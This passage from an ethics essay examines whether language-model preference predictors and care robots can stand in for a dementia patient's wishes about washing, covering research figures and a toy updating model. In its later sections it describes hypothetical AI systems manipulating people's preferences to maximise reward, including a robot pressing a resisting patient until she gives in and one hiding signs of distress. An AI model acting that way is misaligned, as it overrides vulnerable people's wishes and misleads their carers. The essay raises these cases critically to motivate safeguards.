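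Language models may not be the best tool for predicting what a person would have wanted. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that showing several language models 20 of a person's moral decisions made them little or no better at predicting the rest. A small model fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 82% of the time, so the language models failed to use information that the examples contained. A short questionnaire and a simple statistical model might therefore predict Ruth's wishes better than a language model tuned on thirty years of her emails.

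Supporters of the P4 often cite a larger experiment by Park and colleagues, who interviewed more than a thousand people and had a language model imitate each of them. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the imitations reproduced people's survey answers 86% as consistently as the people themselves did. Their actual accuracy is lower, because people don't always repeat their own answers. If people give the same answer 80% of the time when asked again two weeks later, a model that reaches 86% of that consistency is right about 69% of the time. In another set of digital twins, an actual accuracy of 71.7% came to about 88% of the human benchmark. These accuracies are much closer to the relatives' 68% than the 86% and 88% suggest, although the questions were different.

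### Agreeing with a program one has trained

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure, 86.7% agreement, for ACPAgent, a prototype built with the language model GPT-4o. In four workshops in Singapore, 15 people aged 41 to 68 trained the agent to act as their proxy. They worked through five scenarios about CPR, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives in dispute. In each round, participants first entered their preferences and then considered the scenario with the agent. The agent and participants agreed on 65 of 75 decisions.

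This does not show that ACPAgent predicts better than the Swiss models. Suppose Ruth tells a program that she never wants CPR once she is bedbound, and the program then declines CPR in a scenario where she is bedbound. It has applied what she said, which is useful, but it hasn't predicted anything she left unsaid. A fluent explanation may also persuade someone who is unsure about CPR to agree with the program's answer, even if she would have answered differently on her own. To measure prediction, researchers would need to collect people's answers first, hide them from the program, and then compare them with the program's answers.

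Agreement is the right measure for writing a directive, though, because the person has to accept the text as her own. ACPAgent's result is better evidence that software can help people express their wishes than that it can stand in for them when they can't.

### Telling a model what the patient values

A predictor also has to let the person's values affect its answer. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested four language models as medical advisers: GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model received a cancer case and a heart disease case, each in thirteen versions. Twelve versions included a different sentence about what the patient wanted, such as putting quality of life before length of life or the reverse, and one stated no preference. In each of the 104 trials, the model rated how aggressive its own recommendation was, from 1 to 5.

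Basu divided each change in that rating by 4, the largest possible change. The models' average scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.27, or about half a point to one point on the original scale. When the patient's sentence implied that the rating should go up or down, it changed in that direction in 62.5% to 100% of cases. Yet in every trial with a stated preference, the models' output indicated that they had taken it into account. Asking one model to list the patient's values before answering made its recommendations slightly less responsive.

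Two cases are too few to establish how much such models generally change their advice, and newer models may respond differently. A small change can also be correct if one treatment is plainly better whatever the patient wants. But it should worry designers that the models' assurances did not indicate how much their advice had changed. A robot could report that it had considered Ruth's dislike of being handled and then recommend the same wash it would recommend for anyone.

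These experiments mostly concern resuscitation and other medical treatment, and a model that predicts such choices well may be poor at predicting what someone would want when being bathed. *Patient preference predictors revisited* criticises predictors for ignoring the setting, the moment and the people involved, which is a serious omission in personal care. The robot would also repeat a wrong prediction. An accuracy of 70% is an average over people, so if Ruth is one of the people the model gets wrong, the robot could misjudge her every morning, rather than on three mornings in ten.

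### Unnecessary or unhelpful

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the proposal would fail even if the models were more accurate. If the person's writings show what she would want, her family should read them directly, because fine-tuning discards the date, the recipient and whether she was joking. If they don't, the model relies on patterns from the general population, but its output still looks personal. The family has no reliable way to tell whether a prediction reflects her writings or those general patterns.

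In Marchegiani's main example, Alice has brain damage from a car crash and no directive. For most of her life she belonged to a church that taught that withdrawing life support is a sin, and she often repeated this to her family. Shortly before the crash, she told a close friend that she had begun to doubt it, but she kept repeating it to her family because she feared their judgement. A model that learns from how often she said something will probably reproduce the church's view. Giving private conversations more weight would not help, since she expressed both views in private during the same period.

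Marchegiani would replace the P4 with a search tool, the Patient Preference Retriever. It would find Alice's relevant statements and show them word for word, with their dates and sources, sorted into those for and against treatment, for her family and doctors to weigh. The tool would intrude further on her privacy than a P4, because her relatives would read messages she never meant them to see, as well as her friend's messages. Marchegiani suggests that someone bound by confidentiality could check the results first.

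But the dilemma leaves out a common kind of evidence, in which many small facts together support a prediction that none of them settles alone. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, none of the 28 choices given to GPT-4 contained the answer to any of the other 20, but together they raised its accuracy from near chance to about 70%. If Ruth spent decades complaining about hotel showers, choosing women doctors and locking the bathroom door, a model might reasonably infer that she would not want a male carer to undress her, even if she never said so. Marchegiani would not count this as personal evidence in the full sense, because it does not directly express a commitment about the decision. But it is about Ruth, and a daughter who reasoned the same way would seem to know her mother well.

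The objection about tracing still holds after this reply. A daughter can explain that she is thinking of the hotel showers, and somebody can answer that those showers were cold. A P4 can also give a reason when asked, but that reason may not be what determined its answer. The search tool therefore seems better for a family making one grave decision, but it is less suited to a robot in a bathroom at eight in the morning, when nobody is there to read the excerpts.

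Marchegiani also warns against letting the model answer in the patient's own style, since a family may believe it because it sounds like her. Developers can avoid this by having the model report in neutral language. The temptation to imitate her would be stronger with a care robot, because a familiar voice might calm Ruth. But if the robot urged her in her own younger voice to let it wash her, it would be using a guess about her past to wear down her resistance.

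### Why a correct guess may not respect her autonomy

Some critics think a prediction could be right and still fail to respect the patient. Starke and his colleague Jox, who later helped build the Swiss predictor, argued in 2024 that respecting someone's autonomy requires understanding her personal reasons, and that a language model cannot understand them. Earp and colleagues answer that nobody demands such understanding of relatives. If a son accurately reports that his father refused a ventilator, doctors will act on it even if the son never learned why.

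That answer works when the son is reporting something his father said. It is weaker when he is guessing, because others can then judge the guess only by his reasons. This difference is central for another critic, Annoni, who holds that a preference must come from a specific act in which the patient decided for herself, not from inclinations gathered from her emails.

Funer and Hempeler support a similar point with a passage from Buchanan and Brock, who held that an advance directive is "performative, not merely evidentiary". Writing one is an act, like making a promise or signing a contract. A man isn't married until he says yes at the altar, however strong the evidence that he would say it. Dworkin relies on much the same distinction when he refuses to base precedent autonomy on what a person would have decided.

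Earp and colleagues accept that explicit instructions outrank inferences about what a person would have wanted, and they offer the P4 only as a way to improve those inferences. On their account, nobody should use a P4 to infer whether Ruth wanted a daily wash, because she wrote down that she did, but a P4 might help infer what she would have wanted about the male carer.

### Helping people decide while they can

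If a person's own instructions rank higher than a model's inferences, developers might do more good by helping people write instructions. Funer and Hempeler argue for this, though they don't oppose predictors altogether. Websites and apps already take people through their values, show videos, simulate future health states and store the finished document where a hospital can find it. Some are designed for people with dementia. Language models could add conversation, simpler wording and warnings about contradictions, but Funer and Hempeler worry that the models could also steer people or invent medical facts.

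Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply that campaigns for advance care planning have had limited success over several decades. They cite a review by Morrison and colleagues, which found no evidence that such planning affects decisions at the end of life or makes patients more likely to get the care they wanted. This partly counts against predictors too, because if doctors do not act on what patients have told them, a more accurate estimate of what patients would have said may not change much.

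The case for directives is also stronger in dementia than in the examples most common in this debate. Alice had no warning of her crash, but Ruth was diagnosed while she could still decide, and there were perhaps several years in which someone could have asked her about showers, strangers and soft toys. A predictor that fills in her answers is partly making up for the fact that nobody asked.

Several writers would combine the two approaches. Ballantyne and Style suggest that a P4 could fill in a draft directive while the person still has capacity, and Milian and Bhattacharyya propose a living will prepared with a P4's help. Ruth, at 70, might read forty predicted answers, correct six and sign the rest. The answers she had considered would then be her own decisions, and their authority would not depend on the model's accuracy. The danger is that she would skim, since plausible answers are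 easy to approve, and sign an important one late in the list, such as the answer about washing by force, without considering it.

She could instead authorise the predictor, by writing that carers should follow its answers on anything she had not covered. Earp and colleagues want people to be able to say in advance whether anyone may use a P4 for them, which data it may draw on, and how much weight its predictions should have against their relatives' views. Some participants who tried ACPAgent imagined it as a legal proxy, or as a proxy whose decisions a human had to approve.

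Authorising a predictor in advance resembles appointing a daughter to decide. Ruth would have exercised real autonomy in choosing who or what represents her, but she would not have chosen the answers or been able to foresee them, and the company might update the model after she signed. Her authorisation would give carers a reason to consult the predictor about the male carer, but it would be a poor basis for physically overriding her, since she would never have considered the force they were about to use.

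### What the 2026 reply concedes

Earp and colleagues, who now include Rid and Wendler, respond to nearly every published objection. They concede that language models are sensitive to how people phrase a question, that data about a person can misrepresent her, and that families may feel pressure to defer to a confident answer. They propose testing, consent, and a rule that human beings remain responsible for the decision. They answer demands for certainty by arguing that relatives can't offer it either, so the fair comparison is with what happens now. Some patients have no relatives, and for them even a mediocre predictor might be better than nothing. One co-author, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors.

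The reply also changes what a P4 should predict. Earp and colleagues now say it should identify the treatment that fits a person's deeper values, even if she would actually have chosen something else. They give the example of a patient who always refused injections because of a morbid fear of needles. Once she has lost capacity, they say, her carers should not deny her intravenous medicine for that reason.

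This is plausible, but it undermines their proposed test of accuracy, which is to describe imaginary situations to people with capacity and compare the model's predictions with their answers. A woman who is afraid of needles may answer that she would refuse the drip. A model that correctly identifies her deeper values would recommend it, and researchers would count that as an error. To score the model fairly, they would first have to decide which of her answers express her values and which express her fears, and people who know her well might disagree about that.

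Someone could use the same reasoning to dismiss Ruth's shove as a fear that conflicts with her real values. The patient with the needle phobia held her deeper values and her fear at the same time, so the values were clearly still hers, but the dispute about Ruth is whether she still holds the values she had at 70.

### A perfect prediction of the earlier Ruth

Testing a model's accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with its prediction, and so far people with capacity have supplied those answers. Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people shortly before they lose capacity, and again if they recover. This would test predictions closer to the time when they would be used, but people with advanced dementia do not recover, and their last competent answers would still come from before they lost capacity.

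Suppose a model scored perfectly on all these tests. Asked whether carers should wash Ruth when she pushes them away, it would give exactly the answer she would have given at age 70. A follower of Dworkin would value that answer, although he would still give more weight to a decision she had made herself. A follower of Jaworska could accept that the answer was accurate and reply that Ruth may care about other things now. Raising accuracy from 70% to 100% would not reduce their disagreement.

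Sergeant would have carers ask instead what Ruth would choose now, with the values she has now, if she could still decide. A model could produce an answer, but researchers could not check it, because nobody with advanced dementia can regain capacity and say whether the model was right. They could check its predictions of her behaviour, such as whether she is more likely to accept a wash at eleven than at eight. That would help a robot choose when to offer a wash, but it would not establish how much her refusal counts if she pushes the arm away at eleven as well.

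Earp and colleagues say that carers should ask patients about their current attitudes as far as they can express them. These attitudes might be clues to what a patient wanted earlier, or might deserve consideration in their own right. If Ruth's shove is treated as a clue, it is evidence of whether she would have minded this particular machine at 70, and a strong enough email from ten years ago could outweigh it. But no amount of evidence about what she wanted at 70 can cancel the shove if it counts in its own right.

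*AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests using predictors for best-interests decisions instead, particularly in intensive care, where such decisions are common and often have to be quick. This avoids treating the prediction as the patient's own decision. But a best-interests decision in English law takes into account Ruth's present wishes as well as her past ones, and a model of her past can help only with the past ones.

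A designer could still add a predictor to an ethical reasoner, and it might give a 90% chance that the earlier Ruth would have wanted the wash. The programmer could then enter +0.9 for autonomy instead of +1. But if Ruth's autonomous choice is the refusal she is making now with her hand, the entry should be −1 regardless of the prediction.

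## Does storing past preferences freeze a changing person?

Even a perfect record of what Ruth wanted at 70 describes only what she wanted then. If her values have changed and a robot keeps acting on the old ones, it freezes her by holding her to values she no longer has. If her values haven't changed, the robot is doing what she asked. It behaves the same way in both cases, so nobody can tell which is happening by watching it.

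Software that stores a person's preferences can easily keep acting on them after the person has changed. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, tested agents that fetched and put away household objects for 40 simulated users, played by a language model and given unusual tastes. One agent could ask a question before acting and store the answer as a note, but nobody corrected it afterwards. It succeeded 54.1% of the time with the users' original tastes. After the researchers changed those tastes, its success rate fell to 35.7%, below the 44.8% of an agent with no memory. It could still ask questions, but it rarely did, because its notes made every request look clear. In a shopping test, however, the same kind of agent did much better after the change than the one without memory (56% against 27%), so an outdated record can be better than none.

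Agents that also accepted corrections after a mistake recovered to about 69% in the household test. Each correction could replace the old note with a new one. That is sensible for recording someone's favourite drink, but if a care robot kept Ruth's file this way, one shove could erase an instruction she wrote while she could still think the decision through.

### Ways to store one sentence

The simplest way to store Ruth's instruction is as a fixed rule to wash her daily and ignore complaints. The robot then carries on every morning, even when she pushes its arm away. A fixed rule also keeps the robot from seeing evidence that might count against the rule. Ruth could discover that she enjoys the robot seal only because it reached her lap despite her ban, and a robot that enforced the ban perfectly would never have learned this. Staff who can't adjust a rule may also delete it. If someone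 switches off the washing programme after a week of struggles in the bathroom, the robot no longer takes Ruth's wish into account at all.

A list of exceptions makes the rule more flexible. The robot might wash Ruth daily unless she has a fever, the room is cold or she cries. When she refuses, it checks the list and goes ahead if nothing on it applies. This holds her to her earlier wishes whenever she refuses for a reason the people who wrote the list didn't foresee. A change in her values would be especially hard to list, because no sensor can detect one. A broad exception such as "unless she is upset" would cover nearly every refusal, and Ruth wrote "even if I complain" to rule out such exceptions.

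A programmer could instead let the instruction's weight fade with time. Suppose, for example, that it starts at 1 and halves every three years, while a shove always has a weight of 0.4. The robot would override Ruth's shoves for almost four years and then start obeying them, even if nothing about Ruth had changed on the day it switched. Before that day, the robot can hold her to a preference she no longer has, and afterwards it disregards her instruction, however carefully she considered it. While she has capacity, she can restore the weight by confirming the instruction. Once she has lost capacity she can't, so the weight of every wish keeps falling toward zero.

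The robot could also treat the instruction as a starting estimate of what Ruth wants and revise it as she accepts or refuses washes. Misselhorn's moral avatar, which keeps adjusting its user's value profile, works roughly like this. The approach also fits Soofi's view that earlier wishes should inform carers without binding them. Each refusal would slightly lower the robot's estimate of how much Ruth wants to be washed. The robot would have to learn quickly enough not to hold her to preferences she no longer has, but slowly enough that a few bad mornings don't override a wish she had thought about carefully.

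The robot could also leave the conflict to a carer. It would stop whenever Ruth refused, and call the carer after five refusals or at the first sign of broken skin. It would not need to estimate her values, but she could still be held to an old preference if the carer read the same sentence in her file each time and reached the same decision. If the robot called too often, a busy carer might tell it to stop offering washes, which would discard her wish without anyone considering it. Designers can add such a trigger to any of the other schemes, but they still have to decide what the robot does on the mornings before it calls.

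### How many refusals outweigh a sentence

A small model shows how much the starting-estimate scheme depends on its settings. It is an illustration made for this text, not a tested design.

The robot represents Ruth's attitude to washing as a number, +1 if she wants it and −1 if she doesn't. Because of her instruction, its estimate *m* starts at +1. The variance *v* measures its uncertainty and starts at 0.25, or a typical error of half a point. Each refusal is an observation *y* of −1. People push things away for many reasons, so a single refusal is weak evidence. Each observation therefore has a noise variance *r* of 4, or a typical error of two points.

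The standard way to combine two uncertain numbers is to average them, weighting each by 1 divided by its variance:

new *m* = (*m*/*v* + *y*/*r*) ÷ (1/*v* + 1/*r*)

The same formula can take a more convenient form:

new *m* = *m* + *k*(*y* − *m*), where *k* = *v*/(*v* + *r*)

The robot moves its estimate a fraction *k* of the way towards what it has just observed, and the variance shrinks to *vr*/(*v* + *r*). At the first refusal *k* is 0.25/4.25, or about 0.06, so the estimate falls from 1 to 0.88. Repeating the step for *n* refusals in a row gives:

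*m* after *n* refusals = (4 − *n*/4) ÷ (4 + *n*/4)

The 4s that stand alone come from dividing 1 by the starting variance of 0.25. The estimate reaches zero when *n* is 16. If Ruth had been much firmer, so that the starting variance was 0.05, those 4s would become 20s and the estimate would reach zero only at the 80th refusal.

Both results assume that Ruth's attitude stays constant while the robot estimates it. To allow for change, the robot can add extra variance, called drift, before each observation. With a drift of 0.12, *k* at the first refusal is 0.37/4.37, or about 0.08. The estimate falls to 0.83, 0.64, 0.45, 0.26 and 0.09 over the first five refusals, and turns negative (−0.07) at the sixth. The table adds two more combinations.

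| Starting variance | Drift before each observation | Refusals in a row until the estimate is zero or negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 16 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 3 |

Greater firmness in the original wish protects it for another 64 refusals without drift, but for only one more with a drift of 0.12. A designer who chooses that drift has therefore decided that how firmly Ruth felt when she wrote her instruction will hardly matter once she starts refusing. The estimate also becomes unstable. If Ruth accepted a wash on the seventh morning (an observation of +1), the estimate would return to about 0.09.

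Refusals also add up faster when the robot asks more often. With one offer a day, 16 refusals take just over two weeks. With three offers a day and a drift of 0.12, Ruth's refusals could outweigh her instruction by the second evening.

Before researchers can set the drift by measuring how quickly people change, the designer must decide whether it represents changes in mood or in conviction, and measurements can't decide that. A drift of 0.12 before each daily offer adds up to a variance of 3.6 over a month, so Ruth's attitude would typically move by about 1.9 points, nearly the whole distance from +1 to −1. A change that large is believable for moods but not for convictions.

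A follower of Dworkin would set the drift to zero from the day Ruth lost the general capacity to direct her life, because on Dworkin's view nothing she wants afterwards can cancel her earlier decision. Such a follower would also object to counting the 16th refusal against that decision. A follower of Jaworska would allow Ruth's attitude to change, but would want to know whether her refusals express something she values or only something she dislikes. The two could agree on every fact about Ruth's behaviour and still choose different drift settings, so the choice is partly moral.

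Zero is also a questionable threshold. Under a rule to wash Ruth whenever the estimate is positive, the robot in the drift model would wash her despite her fifth shove, because the estimate would be 0.09. An estimate of what somebody wants doesn't by itself give anyone permission to handle her while she resists. It is safer to use the estimate only to decide how often to offer a wash.

### What a run of refusals can't show

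The model treats every refusal as evidence about Ruth's attitude to washing, but she could be refusing for other reasons. Suppose her response to an offer is the sum of three scores: how much she values being washed, how she feels physically that morning, and how she feels about the robot. A response of −1 could mean that she no longer values being washed (−1) and the other scores are 0. It could also mean that she still values being washed (+1) but has a sore shoulder (−2) or dislikes the robot (−2).

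These cases call for a new entry in her file, a painkiller and a different way of washing her, respectively. Another morning with the same robot, at the same hour and with the same shoulder, produces the same total again. Changing the drift or noise settings doesn't help, because they determine how quickly the robot attributes the total to her values and can't split it into its parts.

The model also treats each refusal as independent evidence. If one sore shoulder caused all six, they amount to roughly one observation, and the version without drift should have stopped at about 0.88. Counting them as six raises the robot's confidence each morning without any new information.

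Liang and colleagues' simulated users avoided this problem because they could explain themselves. In one example, a user called Kate first asks for Coke, then says she prefers tea when she is sleepy, and later says she has switched to coffee. Her second statement adds an exception and her third replaces a preference, and the software can tell the difference because she explains it. Ruth's shove comes with no explanation, so it might mean "not when I'm sleepy" or "never again".

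If researchers record only people's choices, it can be hard to tell whether a changed answer reflects a change in values or just noise, even when those people could explain themselves. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney, and analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Every session included six comparisons that each appeared twice. On average, people changed their answers to these between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison was hard.

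Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. Their later answers deserve less weight if they were tired, but more if they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't show why a preference changed, and that software also needs people's reasons. Ruth's reasons are available only while she can still explain them.

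If Sergeant is right that unchosen changes can count, a symptom of dementia can also be a change in values. Dementia could make Ruth care less about being clean and more about being left in peace. A carer would have a good reason to wait before revising her file if they found an infection or a sore shoulder behind her refusals, but not if the only explanation they could give was "it's the dementia".

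### When the robot changes the answer

A robot that learns from Ruth's behaviour also affects it. Designers usually train such systems with a reward function, a formula that scores each outcome, and assume that the person's preferences stay fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its mathematical framework, a person's preferences can change over time, including through the machine's actions, and the designer must say which version of the person scores each action.

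Scoring each moment by what the person wants at that moment can reward an assistant for changing what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose assistant can expose him to conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores −100 because Bob hates the idea, but it turns him into a believer, so every later exposure scores +100. If the assistant plans at least three steps ahead, it gets the highest total by converting him.

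A washing robot could face a similar incentive. Suppose it scores +1 for a wash Ruth accepts, −1 for an offer she refuses, and 0 for leaving her alone. If she would start accepting after ten mornings of pressure, the robot would lose 10 points on those mornings and gain 50 over the next fifty. Pressing her would therefore score 40 over sixty mornings, while leaving her alone would score 0. The robot might arrive while she is drowsy, or keep talking until she gives in. The updating model would then count each acceptance as an observation of +1, and someone reading the log could conclude that she had wanted to be washed all along.

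Carroll and colleagues show that a system that scores everything by a person's past preferences may have an incentive to keep her as she was, or to push her back if she changes, which they call "reward lock-in". A robot that scores everything by what Ruth wanted at 70 looks safer because it can't alter what she wanted then, but it might remind her every morning how particular she has always been about being clean.

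Carrying out the old wish can also make the person come to hate it. In another of their examples, adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that served only his original ambition would help him become a poet and keep encouraging him after he had come to hate it. Similarly, being washed by a machine every day might make Ruth dread the bathroom, and following her instruction would then have caused the refusals that count against it.

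Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences should count and find faults in all of them. Some reward unwanted influence, and others are so cautious that the best action is often to do nothing. One method scores actions by the preferences a person would have developed without the machine. That seems reasonable for someone choosing videos, but Ruth's dementia would change her preferences even without the robot. Philosophers disagree about whether those changes should count.

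Another approach permits only actions that every version of the person would find at least as good as inaction. Offering Ruth a warm cloth would probably pass this test, but forcing her to wash would not. However, the test treats inaction as harmless, and leaving Ruth unwashed for three weeks could give her sores. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard in practice to say what counts as inaction. In a care home, inaction may amount to neglect.

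Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this work. They think influence is unavoidable and propose limits on it, including one on how far a system may shift a person's preferences. Another limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. They would add up this conflict over time and rule out any course of action that takes the total above a set tolerance. Ruth's wish to be left alone may well conflict with her sense of herself as a clean woman. But a robot could reduce that conflict by wearing down her resistance, so the limit on shifting her preferences is needed too.

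Kanwal and Tran also ask whether the person would endorse the whole course of events when she looks back at the end, with the preferences she has by then. This is a good test for someone using a fitness coach but a poor one for Ruth. In her last months she may be unable to look back at all, and she may be placid because nothing she did made any difference.

Even a gentle robot will have some influence. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people often come to value what they chose and think less of what they rejected, especially when their initial preferences were weak. If Ruth was only mildly reluctant at first and the robot left each time she pushed, refusing might become a habit. This is another reason not to treat a long run of refusals as a series of fresh decisions, though it doesn't justify ignoring the push.

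This research is still far from practical care such as helping someone bathe. Carroll and colleagues used toy examples, Liang and colleagues used simulated users, and Kanwal and Tran sketch a theory. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the concern to whole populations and warns that systems strongly aligned with past preferences become increasingly misaligned as conditions change. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) lists assistive robots for older people at home as one use of long-term personalisation. It notes that repeated contact helps a robot learn someone's routines, but that keeping a reliable picture of a constantly changing person remains technically difficult.

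### Safeguards and their limits

The most obvious safeguard is a review date. Soofi recommends seeking consent repeatedly instead of once, and gives the example of a resident who agrees to a psychiatric drug on admission and is still taking it long afterwards. He thinks asking before every dose would be too much work, and that staff should ask when the treatment plan changes substantially. Ruth's carers could likewise review her instruction when she starts a new medicine, changes rooms or begins refusing more often, and on a fixed date if none of these happens.

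But reviews can miss the problem they are meant to catch. Carroll and colleagues warn that periodically retraining a system may not undo lock-in, because by then the person may express the preference the system has instilled. If the robot has worn Ruth down, a reviewer who checks whether she still accepts washes will find that she does. A better review would include a week or so without the robot, during which a care worker she likes offers the wash and readily accepts a "no". Carers also need a rule for missed reviews. The instruction shouldn't expire automatically, but the robot shouldn't keep enforcing it either. It could go on offering washes and stop whenever Ruth refuses.

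A record of who said what and when makes reviews more useful. Ruth's file should keep her sentence in her own words, with the date. It should list separately what her daughter remembers, what the robot has inferred, and each acceptance or refusal, with the time, the method and who was present. New entries should never overwrite old ones. If the robot stores only a current score of 0.09, nobody can tell whether it comes from a firm wish and five refusals or from a person who never cared much either way. Such a file is intrusive because it records Ruth's behaviour in her bathroom over time, so access should be tightly restricted.

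Trying another time or method, unlike waiting, changes one of the terms in the sum. Suppose Ruth refuses nine of ten washes from the robot at eight o'clock but only two of ten from a care worker at the same hour. A single attitude score would record 11 refusals in 20 and obscure the fact that she probably objects to the robot. Carers should change one thing at a time. If the care worker had come at eleven, they couldn't tell whether the person or the hour had made the difference. They also need a daily limit on offers, or the search for an acceptable method will wear her down.

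Stopping when Ruth shows distress protects her whatever her file contains, even if every estimate in the system is wrong. A push or a turned head should be enough to stop the robot. If it stops only when she screams, it will continue through milder distress. People who go limp when they are frightened may never trigger a stop at all. Designers should also avoid rewarding the robot for completed washes, since it could then earn rewards by preventing signs of distress without removing the cause.

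Misselhorn wants care robots to monitor themselves, report regularly on whether they are working properly, and switch themselves off if they become unsafe. These checks would catch a faulty sensor, but they would miss a stored value that the person no longer holds, because a robot that correctly follows that value is working as designed.

Most of the other safeguards depend on human review, and a robot's recommendation can sway the reviewer. Sim and colleagues had participants record a decision about resuscitation before seeing what the software recommended. In 9 of 75 cases, the software recommended the opposite and the participant then said that this matched their wishes. These participants may have found a good argument in the software's explanation, but they were also deciding about themselves, and a carer deciding about Ruth has less knowledge to check a recommendation against. The carer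 should therefore see Ruth first, then the original entries, and the robot's estimate last, if at all. One participant complained that the software was too agreeable. To address this, the robot could present the best evidence against its estimate along with the evidence for it.

### Paper and relatives

A paper directive freezes a person's words until somebody rewrites it. According to Sim and colleagues, advance care planning should be a continuing conversation but often becomes a single event, producing a document that people seldom revise and that clinicians often can't obtain if it was completed elsewhere. But the document has no effect until somebody finds it, reads it and decides that it applies this morning, and that person can see Ruth's face. A document also can't wear her down or learn which tone of voice gets her into the bathroom.

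A relative's memory is more flexible than a stored record, but nobody can inspect it. Ruth's daughter may keep describing the mother she knew ten years ago and insist that Mum never liked fuss, long after Ruth has started reaching for people's hands. She may also remember an old quarrel more vividly than a recent conversation. She may not know when or why her picture of her mother changed, if it did. Relatives can also fail to pass on an earlier wish. One of Sim and colleagues' participants said that his mother had wanted a quiet death, but that he panicked in her last hours and told the doctor the wrong thing. A written record might have helped him. Unlike a record, though, relatives can be argued with, and they may change their minds when they see how frightened someone is.

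A robot could improve on both. It could keep Ruth's exact words, record when she refuses and under what conditions, and show carers a pattern that a tired relative might miss. But its record would be as permanent as one on paper, and the robot could act on it. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) points out that a preference learned by such a robot affects how much force it applies as well as what it does, so a wrong preference can become a safety problem. The robot also wouldn't feel the reluctance that might make a daughter stop and reconsider.

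Its mistakes would also affect more people. Ruth's daughter can misremember only her own mother, and another family will make different mistakes. A manufacturer that chose a default drift would make the same moral choice for everyone who used the robot, most of whom would never know the setting existed. Families and care homes should be able to see that setting, in terms such as "six refusals in a row", and change it.
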